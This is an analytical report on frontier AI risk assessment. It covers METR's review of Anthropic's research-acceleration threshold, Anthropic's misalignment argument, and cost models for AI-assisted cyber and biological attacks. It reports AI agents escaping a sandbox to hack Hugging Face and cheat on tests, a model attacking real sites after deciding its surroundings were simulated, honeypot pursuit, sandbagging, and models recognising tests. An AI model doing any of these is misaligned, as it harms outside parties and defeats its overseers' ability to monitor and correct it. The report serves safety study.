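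METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but says those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Both can be true because METR treats the threshold as an early warning, which should come before the danger is high.

METR also made its own measurement. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. The last column below converts them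 to Anthropic's ninefold example, on the assumption that the index rises steadily when progress is steady.

| Reading | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Yearly gain if the old one was ninefold |
|---|---|---|
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 22-fold |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 1.5 times | 27-fold |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 65-fold |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 times | 81-fold |
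| Upper end of the 95% interval | 2.8 times | 470-fold |

The threshold is well inside the interval, so the data can't show whether progress has doubled. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

The choice of models matters as much as the statistics. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. He argues that this reading no longer fits when Anthropic's newer internal models are added, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who see only released models would get the lower figure.

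Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, making the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A company that starts behind and catches up can also improve faster than the field as a whole. Anthropic's doubling test refers to progress in AI capabilities in general and doesn't specify whether acceleration at one company would be enough.

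#### How much of it is due to AI?

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than the automation of research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This new technique would have made benchmark scores rise faster even if people had done all the research.

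METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that the change was not explained by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

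Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments too, because otherwise the researchers' extra ideas would have to wait to be tested. In the model he uses, progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. Tripling the pace through labour alone takes about 7.4 times as much labour, but only three times as much if experiment compute also triples.

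This is a good reason to be wary when Cotra infers a tenfold speed-up of researchers from a doubling of progress, although she finds that the figure fits informal reports of about twelvefold from Anthropic's staff. It matters less for the grade, because Anthropic's test requires only that the doubling is plausibly "substantially attributable" to automation, and automation could be a substantial cause without accounting for more than half of the increase. It is also debatable whether the extra computing power is a separate cause if the company bought it because AI had made its researchers faster.

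### The dispute over Mythos 5.2

Days after METR published its report in early November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that it had not crossed the automated-research threshold. Mowshowitz accepted the company's other verdicts on the model, including on novel weapons, but rejected this one. Under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here", he contrasted Anthropic's verdict with METR's estimate of 1.9 times, and potentially up to 3. He also complained more broadly that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by feel, though he thinks it usually decides well.

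Anthropic's public case depends on the speed-up being less than twofold, as it said in August that it was. In the same week as METR's report, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which implies that it had not yet met it. It can fairly reply to Mowshowitz that 1.9 is less than 2, that 1.4 is much less, and that benchmark scores on well-specified tasks may exaggerate progress on the messier work that matters. Since July it has also required that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

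The wording of the threshold nevertheless supports the critics. Anthropic counts a doubling that it either observes or expects, so a company that thinks it may be about to double its pace is close to meeting the test. The requirement about further acceleration is also a weak defence of the verdict, because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent such acceleration over the next year. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

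Anthropic has been more cautious about non-novel weapons, where it acts as though its models have crossed the threshold because it can't be sure that they haven't. OpenAI likewise first treated Astra as possibly Critical for cyberattack. By that standard, an estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 should count as crossing the automation threshold. A crossing could make outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report compulsory. It would also trigger Anthropic's plans for ambitious security research and for AI monitoring of all critical development work.

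### OpenAI's verdict and the limits of measuring pace

In September 2026, OpenAI graded GPT-6 Astra below High for AI self-improvement and said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern". The two statements are consistent, because the threshold for High is a model as useful as a mid-career engineer, and an intern is less useful than that. But they suggest that OpenAI's models are close to the threshold, and the company was already aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

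The High threshold concerns the effect on researchers, so a model might reach it without being able to finish every task alone. A hundred agents that each succeed half the time may help a researcher more than one reliable engineer, if the researcher can quickly tell which results are good.

A company that tracks its own rate of progress, as Google does, could miss a great deal of automation. If new ideas are getting harder to find, the company might need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at its old pace, so models could take over the work without progress speeding up. Neither Google's acceleration level nor Anthropic's doubling test would detect that change. Only a test of who does the research, such as Google's automation level or Anthropic's replacement test, could detect it.

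## Judging the risk that a model acts against its developers' intent

A model that does much of a company's research could cause serious damage there without an outside attacker. To judge that risk, an assessor has to know what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what would stop it. Evidence on only one of these can be misleading.

Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far and the one with the greatest alignment risk. To explain this, it compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a careless novice because skilled guides lead harder climbs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* repeats the comparison.

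Suppose, for example, that an older model tries something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 long tasks and succeeds in 1 of every 1,000 attempts. A newer model tries in only 1 of every 100,000 tasks but succeeds in 1 of every 10 attempts. The newer model makes a tenth as many attempts but causes harm ten times as often. Safeguards that stopped nine out of ten of its attempts would only reduce its rate of harm to the older model's.

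Much of the evidence on models' tendencies comes from staged situations. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, frontier models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The researchers were looking for failures, so their cases show that models can behave this way but not how often they would in ordinary work.

### From a pilot to eight claims

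Anthropic first tried to combine the three kinds of evidence in 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a later catastrophe by acting on their own. The report was more reassuring about long schemes, which give a model many chances to make mistakes, than about single harmful actions. An internal team and METR each reviewed the report, and Anthropic (2025) let both see the passages it had removed from the public version.

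In February 2026, Anthropic based its judgment of misalignment risk on prior expectations and an alignment assessment. The expectations came from experience with earlier models, training incentives, and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model even on purpose. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic claimed that any model trained in its usual way was "relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals". By April, Anthropic was calling the risk from Mythos Preview very low but higher than for previous models.

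The August 2026 Risk Report has a more elaborate argument. It covers Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model for internal use only. Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation inside a model, and excludes honest mistakes. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

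Anthropic considers eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe. A model could hold back effort on safety research or sabotage it, plant flaws in code or training data to help a later model, copy itself to outside computers or keep running unauthorised inside the company, or interfere with other AI developers or governments. The argument about these pathways consists of eight claims, most of which Mowshowitz quotes in full:

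1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Part of the evidence is that they are still poor at complex reasoning they don't write down.
2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low. Models do cheat and overstep, but Anthropic thinks they do so only to complete the task they were given.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is very unlikely. Earlier models trained in similar ways did not show it, and models that Anthropic deliberately trained to be misaligned were easy to spot.
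4. Expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts is also low. Anthropic is less confident here, because testers may never create the right context.
5. Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment. For reversible harms, it expects that a model would need several attempts, that someone would notice at least one, and that the company would then stop the rest.
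6. It is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from unknown misalignment that affects behaviour broadly.
7. The eight pathways cover the threats well enough.
8. Risk from misalignment that a person or another model engineers on purpose is low, because it is difficult to do undetected and few people would want the result.

Claims 2 to 6 fit into a formula. For each kind of misalignment, risk is the chance that it occurs, times the harm if it does, times the share of that harm that nobody prevents. Anthropic then adds the risks from the three kinds.

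| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, broad | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

Claims 7 and 8 deal with what the formula leaves out. Claim 1 supports most of the other claims, because if a model could hide its misbehaviour, the lack of observed misbehaviour would be much weaker evidence that there was none.

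### What "low" means

The formula's inputs are words, and Mowshowitz points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so the conclusion depends partly on intuition. Suppose "low" can mean anything from 1% to 10%. Multiplying two "low" factors, as in the last row of the table, then gives a result anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. A reader can't tell where in that range Anthropic means the result to fall.

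The names of the risk levels are easy to mix up. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the system card for Mythos 5 because the summary called alignment risk "low" while the detailed section called it "very low". Seven weeks later, a change from "very low" to "low" made the news as an increase in risk.

Mowshowitz also pointed out that a total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if the risk from engineered misalignment is low, the overall risk can't be very low. Yet Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" overall. Both ratings can be right only if "low" means something different in Claim 8.

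A more serious problem is that the factors are not independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Claim 1 is false. If the claim is true, the chance of severe, broad misalignment is 1 in 1,000 and safeguards fail 10% of the time. If the claim is false, the chance is 1 in 20 and safeguards fail 90% of the time. An assessor who averaged each factor across the two cases and then multiplied the averages would put the risk at about 1 in 2,100. Multiplying the factors within each case and then averaging the results gives about 1 in 430, nearly five times as high, and 96% of that risk comes from the case in which Claim 1 is false.

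The overall level therefore depends mostly on how sure Anthropic can be of Claim 1. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail without Claim 1. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but puts little weight on the evidence, because it comes from tests that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. He also reports that Anthropic often exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training. Grading could teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, which would make the reasoning weaker evidence.

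### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI ran the tests without the guardrails that might normally limit cyberattacks. The models were in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

OpenAI later published a technical report on what followed. From 8 July, agents running on the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in internal software to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might have solutions to their test, and broke into parts of its live systems between 11 and 13 July to cheat. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own models until 20 July.

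OpenAI had missed earlier signs, and it concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes in the same internal software, and a team at OpenAI saw some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led staff to a cyber test, but on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken administrator control of the software. It fixed the flaw they had used and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, a day before the new breakout began.

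The company describes the incident as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The figures support its point about impossible tasks. The 22% of test tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

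This explanation of the cause is convincing, but it offers little reassurance about the future. OpenAI wants persistent models because they can solve hard problems, and it admits it can't ensure that every training task is solvable as intended. Its later review also found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had increased during the training runs behind the incident. Some of this behaviour had succeeded and earned reward, which reinforced it. An assessor tracking those trends during training would have had a warning that they could not get from a score on the finished model.

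The incident weakens Claim 5 more than Claim 1. OpenAI found that the models wrote fairly openly about cheating in their reasoning, so better review could have caught it. Staff saw several signs of the problem but did not connect them. Anthropic argues that someone would notice one of several attempts and that the company would then act, but this depends on people recognising what they have noticed.

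It also fits awkwardly into Anthropic's threat model, because the agents were not pursuing power or trying to help a future model. Mowshowitz argues that most of the damage at OpenAI was incidental, and that Anthropic's eight pathways seem cartoonishly villainous by comparison. An assessment limited to deliberate sabotage could miss a model that breaks into another company to get a better test score.

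OpenAI's models were running without the instructions and checks that customers' versions have. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the company found that its production software and instructions could cut the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. Ordinary customers were therefore probably at much less risk than the incident suggests. This finding is less reassuring for a risk assessment of a company's internal research, where models may run without those protections.

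### Why Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low"

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began reviewing records of its own tests. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident Anthropic found dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. By Mowshowitz's count, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents.

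In one case, Mythos 5 correctly recognised that its next action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that they were simulated. Anthropic later edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked, so a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain the attack.

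Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow in scope. The models were still working on their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop the task, and did not conceal what they did. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That argument is reasonable for customers who use Claude to write letters, but weaker for agents with difficult goals and wide access, because the models overstepped while pursuing a goal that someone had set them.

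Then AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July. It tested several models with their usual safeguards removed and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets on its own initiative. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* identifies this test as the main reason for the change in risk level. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) refers more generally to recent cybersecurity incidents.

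Anthropic raised the level before it had seen AISI's transcripts. That caution was sensible, but the change suggests that the level doesn't follow from the eight claims. Anthropic thought the claims probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. Mowshowitz leans towards "medium". Reading the report made him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments.

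### A test built from the incident

OpenAI turned the incident into a test for later models. It took the hardest tasks from the cyber evaluation and set up honeypots, which are tempting targets placed to see whether a model will pursue them. A model could work on its assigned task or try to break into the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also solved some of the tasks legitimately.

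OpenAI cautions that these figures come from tests run without cyber safeguards and don't describe normal use. Sol's 56% is therefore not an estimate of how often it attacks other systems during customers' tasks, and Astra's zero doesn't show that it would never do so outside the test. Astra did sometimes go beyond its task in AISI's simulated hacking exercises, described earlier.

Astra's improvement on this test is probably real, because a fall from 56% to zero is too large to be chance unless OpenAI ran it only a handful of times. It's less clear what improved. OpenAI had focused on getting Astra to respect security restrictions, so the model may have learned a general rule about staying within its task. It may instead have learned to avoid situations that look like the Hugging Face incident. It's hard to tell which from a test modelled on that incident, but a very different test, such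 as AISI's, can show it.

OpenAI ran a second test in which an automatic reviewer refused to let Astra take an action, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal. This is useful evidence about how the model responds to an explicit restriction, but the agents in July had also found things to do that nobody had thought to forbid.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to read the model's reasoning and count how often it mentions a test. This count is a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

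Another way is to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic tried this with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to pursue reward in whatever way worked. The model often cheated on impossible coding tasks. When the instructions presented the tasks as a test of cheating, it cheated significantly less, and often explained in its reasoning that the test called for not cheating. The same change in instructions made little difference to the model before this training. The specially trained model still seemed well aligned in contexts with no notion of a reward or a grader, so an audit using only such contexts could have missed the problem.

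A third way is to look in the model's internal activity for awareness of being tested. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports on measuring awareness that the model did not express and on suppressing the internal patterns associated with it. If a model behaves well in a test but badly when researchers suppress this awareness, its good behaviour depended on the awareness. If its behaviour doesn't change, the result is more trustworthy, though the researchers may have suppressed only part of what the model uses to recognise a test.

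The value of a clean result depends on how often the model recognises a test and on which tests it recognises, so a single awareness rate isn't enough to judge it. Suppose that 10,000 test runs produce no failures, and that the model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises a random 30% of the runs, the other 7,000 still give an upper bound of about 4 failures per 10,000 uses. If it recognises 99%, only 100 runs are informative and the bound rises to 3 in 100. The worst case is a low overall rate with a very high rate in the few tests that offer a real temptation. These tests are often the most contrived, so they may also be the easiest to recognise.

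Believing that it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 carried out a real attack partly because it had concluded that nothing around it was real. A model that goes through thousands of simulated emergencies in training might reasonably learn that emergencies are usually simulated. More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognize, but they may also make it more likely to mistake real situations for tests, because the two look more alike.

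Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, similarly affects the evidence on ability. A model that sandbagged a test of hacking or weapons knowledge would get too low a grade, which assessors would then use to judge how much harm the model could do if misaligned. OpenAI doubts that it could reliably catch covert sandbagging. Anthropic also acknowledges that sandbagging is hard to detect, and makes an exception for it when arguing that harm from known misalignment is low.

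Mowshowitz adds that a model could underperform without planning to sandbag. It might put less effort into work it is not motivated to do, and its reasoning would then contain no plan to find. He doubts that this causes serious harm yet. But if models did slightly worse on safety research than on other research, safeguards would fall further behind with each generation of models.

### Looking inside the model

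Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, so their evidence doesn't depend on what the model writes or does. This makes it valuable when transcripts are least trustworthy. In its letter, Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not satisfactorily answered a question about such evidence, and cited the case in which Mythos 5 reached a correct conclusion and then reasoned its way past it.

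An internal check adds to an audit when the two fail for different reasons. In the earlier example, a clean audit lowered the chance of a hidden behaviour from 10% to about 4.5%. A clean result from an equally good internal check, whose misses are unrelated to the audit's, would lower it to just under 2%. The second check adds nothing if both miss the same cases.

Evidence from inside a model is hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what the model was "thinking". Researchers can plant a known tendency in a model and see whether a tool for inspecting its internals finds it, but a tendency that arose naturally may look different. Signs that a model is concealing a goal are a good reason to investigate, but finding none doesn't rule out a hidden goal, because the tool captures only part of the model's activity. Internal checks are therefore better used alongside tests of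 behaviour than in place of them.

### Would the assessment have caught it?

Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase alignment risk. It reasoned that the alignment assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model, meaning one that consistently pursued some unwanted goal. Redwood Research challenged that inference.

There are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic would catch a misaligned model. The models it deliberately trained to be misaligned were not subtle, so catching them is weak evidence that it would catch a subtle one. Anthropic became less confident in this part of its argument after the Hugging Face incident. In the AuditBench experiments described earlier, even the best set-up often missed behaviours that researchers had planted.

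Redwood nevertheless does not consider current assessments critical, because a model as capable as Mythos Preview seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the assessment finds. This is probably right for now, but it means that much of the reassurance comes from the limits of what models can do. As models become more capable with each generation, the same assessment would have to support much more of the conclusion.

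Mowshowitz raises a related objection to Claim 6, Anthropic's view that it is somewhat likely to prevent harm from broad misalignment it doesn't know about. He argues that any such misalignment would have got past every check so far, so there is little reason to expect the next check to stop it. The word "somewhat" is compatible with this objection, and Anthropic relies mainly on such misalignment being very unlikely to exist.

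### From earlier models to the next one

Anthropic argues that Mythos 5 and Model 2 probably don't have severe and broad misalignment, and its argument depends heavily on earlier models. It trained those models in similar ways, watched them in use for months, and saw no such misalignment.

The number of earlier models without severe misalignment is, by itself, weak evidence that the next model will be free of it. Suppose Anthropic had built fifteen models and was certain that none was severely misaligned. If each model were an independent draw, that record would still be compatible with an 18% chance that the next one is severely misaligned. To conclude that this is "very unlikely", Anthropic has to argue that the new model is similar enough to the earlier ones.

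A new model often resembles its predecessor closely in its common, mild faults. In the OpenAI study described earlier, assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same failure rates as its predecessor was about as accurate as simulating its deployment. A developer can also correct such a forecast soon after release, because these faults turn up in ordinary use.

OpenAI's recent models give reason not to extend this to rarer behaviour. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent and to work with other agents. Astra differed from Sol in the opposite direction, with a rate of zero on the honeypot test compared with Sol's 56%. In both cases, a change in training seems to have altered behaviour more than the similarity between the models would suggest. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*,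 from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar point about progress in general, which is that researchers can often predict that larger models will improve, but not which particular behaviours will appear.

Good behaviour may not carry over to new situations either. CSIS warns that short benchmarks may not show how a model behaves when it is given long-term goals, conflicting instructions or tools. Two models trained in the same way could therefore behave alike in every familiar situation but differently in a new one.

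A model's abilities can also change how it acts on its tendencies. Mowshowitz argues that a model clever enough to see the risks of a harmful strategy might avoid it while it expected to fail, and adopt it only once it expected to succeed. People often behave this way when they would lose everything by failing. A long record of good behaviour would then be much weaker evidence about the first model able to get away with behaving badly, even if its goals had not changed.

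Anthropic could test its inference more directly by writing down, before it assesses each new model, how often it expects that model to cheat, overstep its task or deceive its users. The similarity argument would deserve more weight if these forecasts were usually right. But if they failed whenever the company changed its training methods, it would have to rely much less on evidence from earlier models when judging a model trained in a new way.

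## Estimating the probability and size of harm

A capability grade shows that a model could help someone do harm, but not how much harm to expect. To estimate that, an assessor has to combine the model's ability with facts about attackers and victims. The usual formula multiplies the number of attacks a year by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the harm each successful attack causes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies this formula to both cyberattacks and biological weapons.

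### A small model in full

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 40 criminal groups each try five times a year to shut down a regional hospital's computers for ransom. Every attempt must get through four steps to succeed, and each success costs the hospital $10 million. An AI model without safeguards makes the groups better at three of the steps and attracts 20 new groups.

| Input | Without the model | With the model |
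|---|---|---|
| Groups | 40 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 5 |
| Break into the network | 30% | 50% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 30% | 50% |
| Reach the main systems | 40% | 50% |
| Disable them and the backups | 50% | 50% |
| **Chance that an attempt succeeds** | 1.8% | 6.25% |
| **Successes per year** | 3.6 | 18.75 |
| **Damage per year** | $36 million | $187.5 million |

The model adds $151.5 million of harm a year, $89 million from the original groups succeeding more often and $62.5 million from the newcomers. Each percentage is the chance of passing a step given that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones, so multiplying them gives the chance of passing every step.

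The number of groups is probably the hardest input to know. If no new groups join, the added harm is $89 million. If the model attracts enough new groups to bring the total to 400, the added harm is $1.2 billion, almost 14 times as much. No test of the model could show which figure is right. The break-in step matters less, since raising the model-assisted chance from 30% to 80% increases the added harm from $76.5 million to $264 million.

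If safeguards keep nine in ten groups from getting the model's help, the added harm in the same calculation falls from $151.5 million to about $15 million.

### Trees, networks and simulation

Attacks can take more than one route, and event trees and fault trees are two ways to map them. An event tree starts from a first event, such as a break-in, and branches at each success or failure. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. If an attacker can try two independent routes with 30% and 20% chances of success, the chance that at least one works is 44% (30% + 20%, minus the 6% chance that both work). If the attacker has time for only one, the chance of success is that of the route chosen.

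A Bayesian network represents the same quantities as linked nodes, each with probabilities that depend on the nodes feeding into it. An assessor can enter a new test score and see how the estimated harm changes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends these networks for decisions about cyber risk under uncertainty.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, the assessor replaces each single number with a range. A computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. This produces a spread of possible harms, which can show the chance of an enormous loss as well as the average. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows a similar model from insurance, in which both the number of disasters in a year and the size of each loss are random.

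Where records are missing, the ranges have to come from experts. In one common procedure, the IDEA protocol, each expert first works alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The group then discusses the answers, and each expert privately answers again. The US nuclear regulator also uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of power plants, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out.

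### Nine models of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines these methods. The team, led by the research organisation SaferAI, modelled nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs who redirect a company's invoices to states that sabotage power grids or steal secrets. The attack steps in each scenario come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

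Their published example is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Without AI, they estimate that 10 groups would each make 200 attacks per year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success. That comes to $102 million of damage a year. As a check, they calculated that each group would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms. Scaled up to the whole ransomware trade, this gives about $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in 2024. The check supports the total more than the separate inputs, since half as many attacks with twice the success rate would give the same result.

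#### How a score becomes a probability

Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each test. For each input, they asked experts to estimate its value if attackers had a model that could solve every task up to the difficulty of a selected one. A new model's score then determines which estimates to use. The probabilities are therefore still expert opinions, and some of the links between test scores and inputs are weak. For example, Cybench is used as a proxy for a model's skill at negotiating a ransom, which it doesn't test.

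The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, they prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. If the humans were right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

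#### What the models show

The best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. Expected damage fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the fall. AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, according to the simulated experts. The simulated experts also often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average. The narrower ranges are a side effect of the method, so the fall is poor evidence that AI makes espionage harder.

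In the small-company ransomware scenario, estimated yearly damage with AI ranges from $8.8 million at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th, a 200-fold difference. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They assume that attackers get past all safeguards and that defenders don't adapt.

The models' starting point is out of date. In October 2025 the best AI system solved 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks, whereas Astra can now break into a hardened browser by itself. The version of the model in which AI can do every task in both tests is probably closer to what AI can do now, and its 95th percentile is $2.9 billion.

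### A model of computer worms

There is better data on computer worms, which spread from machine to machine by themselves. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage, respectively. Two such attacks between 2009 and 2025 suggest a yearly chance of about 13% and an average cost on the order of $1 billion a year.

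Both worms used powerful exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti asked what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers build such exploits within three months, using a model that anyone could download without safeguards. They multiplied attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the likely damage, and estimated that the first major worm attack would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion of expected damage a year.

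They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong forecasting record), with about 20 people in each round. In this scenario, the median expert gave a 41% chance of at least one $10 billion worm attack in 2026, and the median superforecaster gave 15%. Each figure was at least three times that group's estimate without the new AI ability.

The survey also asked about total yearly damage from worms if AI made no further progress. The median answers were $15 billion for experts and $10 billion for superforecasters, at least ten times the historical average. Halstead and Righetti found these estimates implausible. They may be high partly because respondents gave about a 0.1% chance to damage of between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. A 0.1% chance of losing $3 trillion adds $3 billion to expected yearly damage. Few people have a feel for the difference between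 0.1% and 0.01%, but here it changes the estimate by $2.7 billion a year.

### Biological models

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes a similar estimate for a lone attacker. It assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of such an attacker causing an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and no extra deaths in most years.

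Active Site's laboratory trial can't rule out this scenario, because it was too small to reliably detect a rise of 10 percentage points and its participants were beginners rather than science graduates.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. This fivefold rise is close to the nearly sevenfold rise in GovAI's model, but both estimates depend heavily on expert judgement about the same short history, so their agreement only weakly confirms them.

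*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is more cautious about biology. It explains how to calculate the chance that an attack succeeds, but gives no values for the number of attacks or the harm from each. It also notes that AI helps less with physical steps, such as handling materials, unless laboratories become more automated.

### Limits in other industries

An estimate of harm is more useful if someone has decided how much harm is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) surveys the limits that regulators set outside AI. The table lists several of them, along with the US limit on reactor core damage, which is taken from SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*.

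| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
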